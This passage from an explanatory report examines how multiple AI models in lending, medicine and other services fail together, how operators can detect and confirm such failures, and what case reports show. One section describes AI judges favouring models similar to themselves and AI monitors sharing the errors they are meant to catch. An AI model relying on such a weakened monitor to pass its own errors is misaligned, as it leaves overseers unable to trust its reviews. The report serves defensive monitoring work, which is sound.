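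*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) adds evidence from rough estimates of quantities like the number of piano tuners in a city. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers from different models carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. The models tended to miss in the same direction, whereas difficulty alone should have led some to guess too high and others too low. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer keys as possibly wrong, too few to explain the pattern.

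Both explanations are probably partly right. Difficulty accounts for much of the raw agreement on public tests, so a high correlation alone is poor evidence of a hidden common cause. But difficulty alone does not easily explain the human comparison or the one-sided errors.

Zinner also found that models failed together 4.3 times as often (interval 3.4 to 5.9) when he gave them sharply conflicting instructions. He presents this as a stress test and doesn't claim that such conflicts are common in practice. Giving models the same wrong evidence increased joint failures only modestly in an older group and made no clear difference in a newer one. Still, a lender that found almost no excess correlation on ordinary applications could not assume that its models would fail independently when they all received the same confusing document.

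### What each answer means for an operator

When three models wrongly refuse an applicant, the reason they all erred makes no difference to that applicant. Knight and Leveson wrote of their programs that, operationally, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". An operator that wants to know how many bad decisions are getting through should therefore use the all-wrong rate without adjusting it for difficulty.

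The right remedy depends on why the models share errors. If the cause is that some cases are hard for every model, buying a fourth model of similar ability will achieve little. The lender would do better to identify the hard applications and decide them another way, or to wait for models that handle them better. Its underwriters will probably struggle with some of these cases too. Shared errors of this kind occur at a fairly steady rate as long as the mix of applications stays the same.

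If the models share a flaw, a differently built model may catch the mistake, and so may an ordinary underwriter who finds the case easy, so real diversity is worth paying for. The danger is also greater, because a flaw in a shared component can affect easy cases as well as hard ones and can appear suddenly when that component changes.

To investigate why all three models got the same applications wrong, the lender could mix those applications with others and give them all to underwriters who don't know the models' verdicts. If the underwriters quickly agree on the right decision, the models probably share a flaw, but if the underwriters are split, the applications are probably hard. A mixed result would be unsurprising, since Brilliant and colleagues found that both hard problems and unrelated errors caused joint failures among just 27 programs.

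### What models have to share

If shared flaws matter, models with more in common should fail together more often. The clearest evidence comes from medical images. Choi and colleagues tested models that outline polyps, a heart chamber, brain tumours and two structures in the eye. Their groups of four models were equivalent to 1.6 to 2.9 independent ones. Each model combined an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, with a small component that draws the outline from those features. This resembles a market in which several companies build products on a few base models.

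Models that used the same encoder succeeded and failed on almost the same images, even though the researchers trained each model's second component separately. Across the five tasks, their quality scores had an average correlation of 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.40 to 0.75 for different encoders of the same family and 0.19 to 0.65 for encoders of different families. Choi and colleagues also tested whether hard images could explain the much greater similarity among models with a common source. They estimated each image's difficulty from one set of encoder families and removed its effect from the results of the others, which avoids some of the circularity that Jo and colleagues describe. After this adjustment, the difference between closely related models and the rest grew.

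Further training may not reliably restore independence. When Choi and colleagues trained the encoders further on the task, the contrast between related and unrelated models shrank, but partly because unrelated models sometimes became more alike.

With language models, the maker is a much weaker guide to shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method of reading the verdicts it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the joint errors would have occurred even if the models had erred independently, because each was often wrong. The share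 of false claims that both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

Zinner sorted models into clusters according to which questions they failed on. The clusters matched the models' developers no better than chance. This is compatible with the finding of Kim and colleagues that models from one company make more similar errors, since a small average effect can exist without producing distinct clusters. For an operator, both findings lead to the same conclusion that two models built on the same base are close to being one model, while models from different companies may or may not make different errors.

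Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared errors than a model's brand. They could not see how companies had made the models, so they used the models' answers to infer how similarly two models produce text. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. If having one answer makes the other easier to compress, the two share some structure. They then removed the part of this similarity that came only from the answers' length and characters.

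Pairs of models with less structure in common gave the same wrong answer less often on each of ten sets of unrelated test questions. The average correlation was −0.216 after Tieman and Markou adjusted for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. This link is weak and would be a poor basis on its own for choosing two models, but it was more useful for choosing groups. Groups of five selected this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other groups of equal ability. The result also bears on the dispute about difficulty. The prompts had nothing to do with the test questions, so something in the models themselves helps determine which of them fail alike.

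### What benchmarks can't show

The all-wrong rates in Chen's tests range from 0% to 12.7%, but none of them is an estimate for a bank or a hospital, because researchers choose test cases to suit their studies. Chen included hard problems because strong models rarely fail together on easy ones. Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Knight and Leveson tested their programs only on unusual radar events, and estimated that a million of these would correspond to about twenty years of real operation.

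A benchmark with a fixed set of questions also can't reflect a change in the mix of cases. In the earlier example where 11.6% of the lender's applications are hard, its three models are all wrong on about 92 applications a day. If a recession doubled the share of hard applications, that number would rise to about 184.

Benchmarks also provide little information about whether models all fail at the same time. A typical test puts a fixed set of questions to a fixed set of models, which can reveal questions that every model gets wrong. If an outage, a bad update or a corrupted data feed disrupted the test, researchers would normally treat it as a fault in the experiment and run the test again.

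Even a test repeated every year can mislead if it reports only average accuracy. *When AI Systems Systemically Fail*, an account of research at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that researchers followed several versions of a model over several years and found that it became more accurate mainly for people whom other models already classified correctly. A lender's three models could all improve in this way while the number of applicants whom all three misjudge stays the same.

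Finally, most benchmarks count every error equally. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of a program's 241 results was wrong, although 240 were intermediate steps and only one was the decision to launch. Two lenders with the same all-wrong rate could suffer very different harm if one wrongly refuses small overdrafts and the other approves mortgages that people can't repay.

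## How operators can detect and confirm a coordinated failure

An operator has to notice a failure among live decisions whose correct answers it mostly doesn't know yet, whereas researchers running a benchmark have an answer key. Some evidence arrives within seconds and some takes months, and the fastest signals generally reveal the least about whether the answers are right. More than 30 leaders from banks, insurers and regulators discussed this problem at an April 2026 workshop on testing AI in finance. Naman Goel's *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* reports that their poll ranked the question of whether monitoring can detect harmful failures in time among the hardest to answer credibly with current methods.

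### Outages and error codes

The earliest signals come from ordinary software monitoring, which records whether each model responds, how quickly, and how many errors it returns. This monitoring detects concentration failures well. If the lender's reading and checking models both stop responding at 9:02, staff know within minutes that something has failed, and can guess that the two providers share a cloud company.

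Silent failures pass all these checks. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects 36 publicly documented failures, mostly of AI systems. In 19 of them, no alert went off, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure failures and 30 days for failures of the tests or metrics that should have measured quality.

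These medians are based on four and five incidents, and Bajaj defines the second kind of failure as silent, so its slow detection is partly a result of the definition. Public records probably also overrepresent failures that did harm before anyone noticed. Bajaj judged that a known type of monitor could have caught most of the failures involving drift, faulty connections between systems or poor evaluation if it had been installed.

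### Drift in inputs and decisions

Within hours, an operator can compare today's cases with those of a normal period. Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) for this. They sort cases into bands and calculate, for each band, its share in the normal period (e) and its share now (a). The index is the sum over all bands of

(a − e) × ln(a / e)

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is 0 if nothing has changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a large shift.

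Suppose a tenth of the lender's applicants are paid weekly, and the reading model starts recording their weekly wages as monthly ones. For simplicity, assume that their incomes resemble everyone else's and that the mistake puts all of these applicants in the lowest band.

| Recorded monthly income | Normal share | Share after the fault | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $2,000 | 20% | 28% | 0.027 |
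| $2,000 to $5,000 | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| Over $5,000 | 30% | 27% | 0.003 |

The total PSI is 0.035, only about a third of the 0.1 at which most lenders would look more closely, even though a thousand applicants a day now have about a quarter of their true income on file. The fault would have to affect about 17% of applicants for the index to reach 0.1. If the lender calculated the PSI for weekly-paid applicants alone, it would be far above any threshold.

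The rule of thumb also works poorly for large and small samples. When nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (number of bands − 1) / (number of new cases), provided the normal period has many more cases. For three bands and 10,000 applications, the average is 0.0002, so 0.035 is far too large to be noise, and this lender could set a much lower threshold. With ten bands and 100 cases, the average is 0.09, and chance pushes the index above 0.1 about a third of the time, compared with 2% of the time for 200 cases.

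*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same pattern in tests of the PSI and four other detectors. The tests used a standard dataset of personal incomes and simulated 30-day periods, some with gradual drift and some without. The PSI raised frequent false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 cases and became steadier on larger ones.

Even a well-tuned drift monitor detects only that the inputs have changed. If the provider updates the reading model and the payslips stay the same, a monitor on the payslips won't detect the update. The lender finds the misread wages only because it measures the figures that the reading model passes to the scoring model. A drift monitor also goes off when a marketing campaign attracts younger applicants, even though the models may handle them well.

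Shifts in the decisions themselves are often easier to spot. If the lender normally refuses 30% of applications, the daily number of refusals varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 46. If it now refuses every weekly-paid applicant, refusals rise by 700 a day, or about 15 standard deviations. Real refusal rates vary more than this because they also depend on weekdays and paydays, but a jump from 30% to 37% would still stand out. A hospital could similarly monitor the share of patients its models flag as urgent.

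A refusal rate can rise for good reasons, such as a recession, and it can stay level while the models wrongly accept as many people as they wrongly refuse. Operators need several kinds of measurement because each covers only some failures. Bajaj cites work by Pandey on seven ways AI agents fail, in which no standard metric detected more than two.

### Cases with known answers

Known-answer cases show directly whether the models are still right. Suppose the lender chooses 200 past applications that all three models normally decide correctly, and sends them to every model each morning. Any new error deserves attention. If a fault affects a random 1% of applications, there is an 87% chance that the set includes at least one affected application. But if the fault affects only weekly payslips and the set contains none, this test will never detect it. The set should therefore deliberately include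 rare kinds of applicant, even if that makes it less typical.

Testing all the models at the same time helps to identify a shared cause. If the lender's reading, scoring and checking models all fail the same cases on the same morning, the failures are connected. The lender can then give the scoring and checking models the correct income figures directly. If their answers become correct, the reading model passed its error on to them. If their answers are still wrong, they have a problem of their own.

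Known-answer cases have limits too. A stored application usually includes a stored credit record, so testing with it won't reveal wrong records in the live feed from the credit bureau. Established answers also go out of date. A loan that was sensible when interest rates were 2% may not be at 7%. And if the cases leak into a provider's training data, the model may get them right from memory, so operators should keep them private and replace some regularly.

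### When agreement changes

Measuring how often the models agree takes no extra work, since the lender already records this when it sends disagreements to underwriters. If one model breaks, disagreements rise. Suppose the three models' errors are independent and the reading model's error rate jumps from 5% to 15%. Disagreements then rise from 1,425 a day to about 2,325. This overloads the underwriters, but they still see most of the affected files.

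A sudden fall in disagreement can be more dangerous. Suppose the checking model's provider switches to the base model behind the reading model. Each model is still wrong 5% of the time, but these two now err on exactly the same applications. Disagreements fall from 1,425 to 950 a day, while unanimous errors rise from about one to 25. The underwriters would probably welcome the lighter workload. Disagreements would also fall to 950 if all three models had improved, from 5% errors to about 3.3%. Operators can tell which change occurred only by using cases with established answers.

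Statisticians can estimate error rates from how often raters agree, without knowing the correct answers, but the usual methods fail when errors are coordinated. The Dawid–Skene method, for example, infers each rater's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. It assumes that errors are independent given the true answer, so it treats a shared error as evidence that the raters are right. When Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper bound on how often models made the same errors in classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the actual rate exceeded that bound for most pairs of models.

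They also developed a more reliable method, which gives a minimum number of shared errors. The operator gives each model two opposite claims, exactly one of which is true, and asks about each separately. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, even if nobody knows which claim is false. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models face 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the operator can be certain of those 6 shared errors without knowing any answers.

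The method cannot detect the other 4, because in those a model rejected the true claim and so gave a consistent answer. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no one can tell a consistent shared mistake from a correct answer using verdicts alone. In their tests, the method caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, after they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. It would probably miss the misread payslips, because a model that mistakes weekly pay for monthly would accept "this is monthly pay" and reject "this is weekly pay", and those answers are consistent.

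### Blind review and late outcomes

An operator can find consistent mistakes by having people decide a random sample of cases. The lender should draw this sample from the models' unanimous decisions, since people already decide the rest. Reviewers should work from the original payslips instead of the extracted figures, and they should not see the models' verdicts, because people tend to follow a suggested answer.

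If 300 randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the reviewer can rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. The general version is called the rule of three: after n cases without an error, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For this lender, 1% could mean up to 100 bad decisions a day. Bajaj proposes a limit of one failure per 1,000 requests for credit decisions and medical triage, with serious failures counting more. Even ignoring that weighting, showing that a system meets this limit takes about 3,000 reviews without an error, or 60 working days at 50 reviews a day.

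Review finds large failures sooner than small ones. If a fault makes 5% of unanimous decisions wrong, a daily sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one wrong decision. At 0.5%, the chance is 22%.

Reviewers make mistakes as well. If underwriters misjudge 2% of files, they will wrongly flag about six of 300 correct decisions. Naman Goel reports that some workshop participants questioned whether human judgement is a gold standard, because evaluators often disagree unless they have detailed rules. A second underwriter should therefore check each flagged decision before anyone counts it as an error.

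Outcomes are the last evidence the lender gets from its own cases. If borrowers who should have been refused start missing payments after six months, the lender will have made about 1.8 million further decisions by then. Repayment records also exclude people the lender wrongly refused. To learn about them, the lender could lend to a small random share of the applicants its models reject, but this costs money and is acceptable only where a bad loan would not seriously harm the borrower.

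Once outcomes arrive, software can search them for a change in the error rate, but standard detectors perform unevenly. *What Changed?* (2026) reports tests of several detectors on artificial data in which the link between inputs and correct answers changes at known points. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley avoided false alarms only at a setting where it missed every change in one of the main test streams. ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in that stream. The detectors tuned to avoid false alarms still raised them when only the mix of inputs had changed, and retraining the model would have been the wrong response. The paper's own method made no mistakes in the same tests, but its creators chose those tests, and real outcomes are much messier than artificial data.

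Published scores for such detectors are also hard to compare. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) points out that one failure often triggers several alarms, and that benchmarks have no consistent rule for counting the later ones as correct or false. One common combined score can't be calculated for a detector with fewer than two false alarms. An operator would learn more by planting faults in its own stored data and measuring how long its monitors take to detect them.

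### Comparing firms

Some coordinated failures are too small for any one firm to notice. Suppose 20 lenders, each with 10,000 applications a day, use models with the same new flaw, and each wrongly refuses an extra 0.3% of applicants. Each lender then has 30 extra refusals a day, well within its ordinary daily standard deviation of 46. Together the lenders have 600 extra refusals in one day, nearly three times their combined standard deviation of about 205. This assumes that the lenders' daily fluctuations are independent, so a holiday or an economic shock that affected them all could produce the same jump.

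Comparing lenders can also help operators tell a model failure from a change in the economy. If loan refusals rise at every lender, the economy is a plausible cause. If they rise only at lenders that use a certain provider's model, that model is the most likely cause, unless those lenders also serve a different kind of applicant.

These slow failures may become visible only across firms. The consortium on AI in UK finance, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly chair, has examined them in a workshop on contagion. According to the Bank of England's minutes of the consortium's June 2026 meeting, members thought that regulators would have to help firms see what is happening elsewhere. They also suggested that supervisors ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain the behaviour of AI systems, as well as whether each firm can use them safely.

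The need for firms to share information is probably growing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that advanced AI is linking financial firms more closely through common technologies and providers. Participants in the April workshop also wanted firms to share information about incidents more systematically. Without such sharing, each of the 20 lenders can see only its own 30 extra refusals.

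### Why alarms should not simply be added up

An operator that follows all these signals will get false alarms. Suppose the lender has ten monitors and each raises a false alarm on 1% of days. If the monitors are independent, at least one will raise a false alarm on about 35 days a year, but three or more will do so on the same day only about once in 24 years. Three alarms on the same day would therefore seem almost certain to mean a real failure.

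But monitors that share inputs are not independent, for the same reason that models are not. A public holiday can change the mix of applicants, the refusal rate and the rate of agreement at once. If two harmless days a year each set off three monitors, the lender will have 48 false emergencies in those 24 years instead of one. Ten alarms that depend on the same data feed are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Before adopting a rule based on several alarms, the lender should check how often they coincided in past periods when nothing was wrong.

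Frequent testing adds to the problem because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, produces more than one false alarm a day on average. *What Changed?* warns that running such a test on each new block of data is not valid for continuous monitoring. The lender needs methods that control false alarms over the whole monitoring period, or at least much stricter thresholds for each test.

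Too many alarms can be as bad as too few. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* notes that engineers who get constant alarms start to ignore the monitors or switch them off. According to Naman Goel, participants in the April workshop complained that their teams already had too many metrics and dashboards but weren't clear enough about what counts as an acceptable result.

### When the monitor has the same fault

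Operators can also have another AI model review the decisions, but it may make the same mistakes as the models it monitors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. They first needed a measure of resemblance that would not count two models as similar just because both are usually right. Their measure is

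(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. In the earlier example with r = 0.4, two of the lender's models agree on 94.3% of applications, which sounds high. But two independent models with 5% error rates would agree on 90.5%, so their similarity is (0.943 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.4. For questions with more than two options, the measure also takes into account whether the models chose the same wrong answer and how confident they were.

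Nine AI judges marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

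Using a judge from another company does not solve the problem, because the judges favoured models similar to themselves, whoever had made them. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and, like Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and they showed a correlation without establishing its cause. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a newer and better monitor is more independent.

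Gorbett and colleagues measured how many of a model's errors a second model's disagreement can reveal. When they read each model's verdict from its internal activity, the second model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors and shared the rest. Reading internal activity instead of using the models' answers reduced shared errors from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1%, but only because the readings were more accurate. Errors in the readings were at least as correlated between models as errors in the answers.

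The researchers also trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that both models accepted. On material like its training data, it ranked a random shared error above a random correct agreement 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On new kinds of material this fell to about 65%, and in some tests the detector did worse than guessing. A simpler method, which flagged the claims where the models' readings were least confident, scored 71% to 77% on the same measure and needed no examples of shared errors. Still, reviewing the most suspicious tenth of claims found more than twice as many errors as reviewing a random tenth. Such scores could therefore help a lender decide which unanimous decisions its underwriters review first.

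The most accurate method was a general test of whether each model's internal activity marked a claim as true, which ranked shared errors correctly 90% of the time. Adding the second model's activity to the specialised detector brought no benefit. A monitor's accuracy may therefore matter more than special training in finding shared errors. All these methods need access to the models' internals, which operators that buy a commercial service usually don't have.

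An operator can still test an AI monitor by its behaviour. Tieman and Markou argue that audits should measure how models relate to one another and check those measurements against a failure that matters. The lender could mix known wrong decisions, including some based on misread payslips, into the files that the monitor reviews and count how many it catches. If the monitor receives only the income figures extracted from the payslips, it will miss the payslip errors however good it is.

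### Confirming a suspected failure

A suspicious signal doesn't establish that a failure has occurred or what caused it. To find out, an operator can change one thing at a time and see whether the answers change. The operator can only do this if it has kept the original inputs, the models' answers and the model versions that produced them.

The lender starts by rerunning 500 stored applications from the week before the alarm through the current models and comparing the results with the answers recorded at the time. Language models' answers can vary from run to run, so the lender runs the current version twice. If the two new runs differ on 1% of applications but the new and old answers differ on 8%, something in the system has changed. If an earlier version is still available, the lender should also run this week's applications through it. Such tests matter most with an outside provider,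 because the firm may be able to test only inputs and outputs, as participants in the April workshop noted.

Next, staff compare the date of the change with the change logs of every component and provider. A match suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, because if a lender's suppliers make 100 changes a year at random times, there is a 42% chance that at least one falls in the two days before any given alarm. Logs may also be incomplete. According to the Bank of England, members said at the consortium's February meeting that firms have limited control over providers' updates, which often come at short notice. Where possible, the lender should reverse only the suspected change and repeat the test.

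The third check is to swap the data feed. The lender runs the same applications with records from a second credit bureau, or with figures staff have copied from the original documents. If the answers return to normal, the models were probably working correctly on false data. This check can reveal that apparently separate faults in several models have a common source.

So far, the lender knows only that the models' answers have changed, and the new ones might be better. It needs to take a random sample of the affected cases and compare the models' answers with decisions made by people who haven't seen them. A small sample can confirm a large fault. If the normal error rate is 5%, the chance of finding five or more errors in 20 cases is about 0.3%. The lender should define the affected group before looking at the answers, because 20 files picked for looking wrong prove very little.

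The results together suggest a cause.

| What the checks show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same inputs get worse answers after a certain date, and the earlier version still works | An update |
| The answers recover when the data comes from another source | A faulty data feed |
| Old and new versions do well on past cases but badly on current ones, and the data is correct | A change in the world |
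| Old and new versions fail on past cases as well | A long-standing flaw, perhaps from a common base model or overlapping training data |
| The errors disappear when staff remove certain text from the documents | An attack |

More than one row may apply, and the checks can't always separate them. For example, two models built on the same base model may look just like two trained on the same records. Even an incomplete diagnosis helps operators set the failure window, because a long-standing flaw may have affected decisions for years, while a faulty update can only have affected decisions made since its release.

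### Deciding in advance what to look for

Staff will do these checks faster if they decide beforehand which evidence they need. A separate workshop of the UK consortium, on unusual and novel uses of AI, proposed a general method after members noticed that quite different systems failed in similar ways. The Bank of England's June minutes list four steps: identify the type of failure, detect how it shows up in practice through observable signals, identify the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply pre-defined controls to contain it.

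Identifying a failure before detecting its signals makes more sense for planning than during an incident, when it seems backwards. An operator can list the failures it fears, then choose the signals, evidence and controls for each. For the misread payslips, the signal could be a jump in refusals of weekly-paid applicants. The minimum evidence could be 20 randomly chosen payslips with the extracted figures and the model's version number, and the control could be to stop automatic decisions for that group.

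The third step sets a limit on investigation, so that staff don't keep looking for certainty while the failure continues. Deciding on the minimum evidence also exposes gaps in record-keeping, such as version numbers that a provider doesn't disclose, while there is still time to fix them.

Industry members and outside experts proposed the four steps, which are not Bank or FCA policy. The minutes give no results from firms that have tried them, so it is unclear whether they shorten real incidents. The steps work best for failures that somebody has anticipated. For other failures, members suggested war games in which staff explore how systems might behave when they receive unfamiliar data. The consortium's co-chairs said in June that a final publication later in 2026 would bring together the findings of all its workshops.

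## What case reports show about simultaneous failures

Accounts of real incidents show how long people took to notice a failure and what they did before they understood it. Few published accounts involve several AI models making high-stakes decisions at once. Most of the useful ones cover similar cases, such as a single model that many hospitals used, or trading programs that predate modern AI.

### One sepsis model at 24 hospitals

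Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial AI system, to alert staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems before and after COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and the model produced 953 alerts a day, one for every 11 patients. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and the model produced 1,363 alerts a day, one for every five.

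Nurses at the University of Michigan were the first to notice that there were too many alerts. After they reported this, the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

A monitor could have picked up the change sooner, but only by tracking the share of patients with an alert rather than the number of alerts. In the week after the first cases, the hospitals had 911 alerts a day, about as many as usual. But patient numbers were already falling, so the share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 11%, and a week later it was 15%. Someone watching only the number of alerts would have noticed the change at least a week late. A small hospital watching only its own figures might have seen no change, because the increase was general among large hospitals but uneven among small ones.

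It is less clear that the model was failing. Wong and colleagues didn't measure its accuracy, and hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average and can explain part of the rise. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have covered 14% of those who remained. The actual figure was 21%, which took another 410 alerts a day. Many of these may have been justified, since more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues add that even a correct alert might have led staff to the wrong response, because many hospitals built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections and COVID-19 is viral.

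The study confirmed a surge in alerts across many hospitals, but not a surge in errors, and it was published about a year and a half after Michigan paused its alerts. Michigan did this before diagnosing the problem. That was probably reasonable when nurses were overwhelmed, but a pause also removes correct alerts, and the study doesn't report what happened to patients in the meantime. Its advice is more about governance than retraining. It recommends that health systems using AI alerts be able to assess them and switch them off quickly.

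### Similar trades in August 2007

Unlike the hospitals, which shared a model, the investment funds that lost money together in August 2007 had each built their own models and kept them secret from one another. These quantitative funds, or "quants", used statistical models to pick shares. Many were market-neutral, meaning that they bought shares their models rated as cheap and bet against an equal value of shares rated as expensive, so that their gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out.

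*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) reconstructs the week in which quantitative hedge funds lost heavily. The large losses came on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, although the wider market moved little and other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses. The losses continued on Thursday, and a price recovery on Friday reversed much of them. Newspapers reported that some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds had lost between 5% and 30% that month. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row, which would practically never happen if the bank's risk calculations were right.

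Khandani and Lo attribute the losses to sudden selling by one or more large funds, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments, and not to a breakdown of any particular algorithm. These funds' sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and their purchases to close out bets pushed up the prices of shares that similar funds had bet against. Other funds then reached their loss limits and sold too. This contagion spread between the models through market prices and did not require a bug in any of them. It is the kind of feedback that Meng and Chen's multiplier describes.

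The funds could see their losses straight away. On 9 August, while the losses were still mounting, an analyst named Rothman published a report in which he blamed forced selling. His explanation was hard to test because the funds wouldn't disclose their positions. Khandani and Lo instead simulated a simple strategy that each day bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and bet against the best. It lost money on the same days as the funds, which fits the forced-selling explanation but doesn't prove it.

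In a follow-up study a year later, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million trades and found signs that the selling had begun in July. They dated one burst to between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one to the morning of 6 August. They also found that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, appeared to have pulled back from 8 August, which made each sale move prices further.

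In 2007 they had also written that some industry insiders already knew what had happened. By 2008 they thought those insiders might not have understood the wider situation they were trading in. Each fund knew its own positions but not how many others held the same ones.

In the meantime, many funds cut their positions, which is sensible for one fund that is losing money for unknown reasons. Because they did it together, they deepened the losses, and they then missed part of Friday's rebound. Lenders would run the same risk if they all stopped lending at once to check their models, because the pause itself could put borrowers out of business.

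Khandani and Lo expected any repeat to be milder because managers now knew how crowded their field was. Their later study suggests, however, that the selling continued until the end of 2007. They call both accounts tentative and doubt that outsiders will ever get the data for a conclusive one.

### A faulty file behind several chatbots

On 18 November 2025, a failure in Cloudflare's network kept many people from reaching ChatGPT or Claude, two chatbots from rival companies, though both models were working. Both services relied on Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites.

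Cloudflare published its own explanation the same day, in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. A database change had doubled the size of a file that the company regularly sends to machines across its network. The file now exceeded the traffic-handling software's size limit, and the software crashed. Automated tests caught the problem within minutes, but most traffic didn't flow normally again for about three hours.

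Part of the delay came from a wrong diagnosis. Cloudflare generated a new copy of the file every five minutes, and at first only some copies were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. The company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, then went down too. This seemed to support the theory but turned out to be a coincidence. Engineers eventually traced the fault to the file, stopped distributing it and restored an earlier version.

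The same fault also caused failures that an operator counting only error messages would have missed. The file supplied data to a machine-learning model that scores how likely each visitor is to be a bot. Visitors got error pages on Cloudflare's newer software, but on the older software traffic continued and every visitor received a score of zero. Websites that blocked suspected bots could therefore have turned away real people.

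Cloudflare promised stricter checks on its own files and more switches for turning features off. On 5 December, before it had finished that work, a change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw caused another outage that lasted about 25 minutes.

### Test cases that every service got wrong

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, come closest to documenting a silent failure across models from different makers. They compared three commercial services for each of three tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, recognising spoken commands, and naming the emotion on a face. The services came from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and an earlier audit had collected their answers on eleven standard datasets between 2020 and 2022.

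On every dataset, all three services were wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. The rate at which all three were wrong ranged from 0.2% to 18.1%. On one set of about 62,800 texts, the services had error rates of 7.8%, 9.5% and 12.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 57 texts, but they were all wrong on about 2,450, which is half of the best service's mistakes. In those cases, a customer who checked the best service against the other two would still have received a unanimous wrong answer.

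The cause of these shared failures is unknown. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Toups said the researchers knew nothing about the services' training data or underlying models. The difficulty of the images probably plays some part, although the researchers had no trouble labelling the faces that all three services misread. Whether emotions can be read from faces is also disputed, so some of the "correct" answers are open to question.

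The researchers' second dataset, from skin-cancer screening, contained the verdicts of three models and two dermatologists on 656 images. The dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did, so a human second opinion may be less independent than it looks. But only the models' results were more alike on darker skin than on lighter skin, so people and models didn't share every weakness.

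In the same study, updates mainly helped with cases that other models already got right. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service corrected 303 of its earlier mistakes on one set of texts, and at least one of its two rivals had already got each of those texts right. Across all the improvements the researchers examined, cases that both rivals had got wrong made up 27% of possible corrections but only about 10% of actual ones.

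The failures in this study involved photographs, recordings and texts in test collections, though summaries often describe them as people whom every service failed. Toups told Stanford HAI that the team didn't know where customers used the services or who was affected, so the study can't show that anybody lost a job or a loan. The team found the pattern by comparing three companies' answers, not by monitoring live use. Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers, suggested that the companies might not know that they were failing the same people.

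### November 2026: which system had failed?

In several of these cases, people acted before they knew the cause. In the US outages of November 2026, public discussion settled on one cause before there was much evidence for any.

On Friday 13 November, air traffic controllers began to get unreliable radar data and radio contact. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide from about 3:54 to 8:15 p.m., except for medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement. Ryan (2026) reported that night in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that more than 3,500 aircraft were already in the air.

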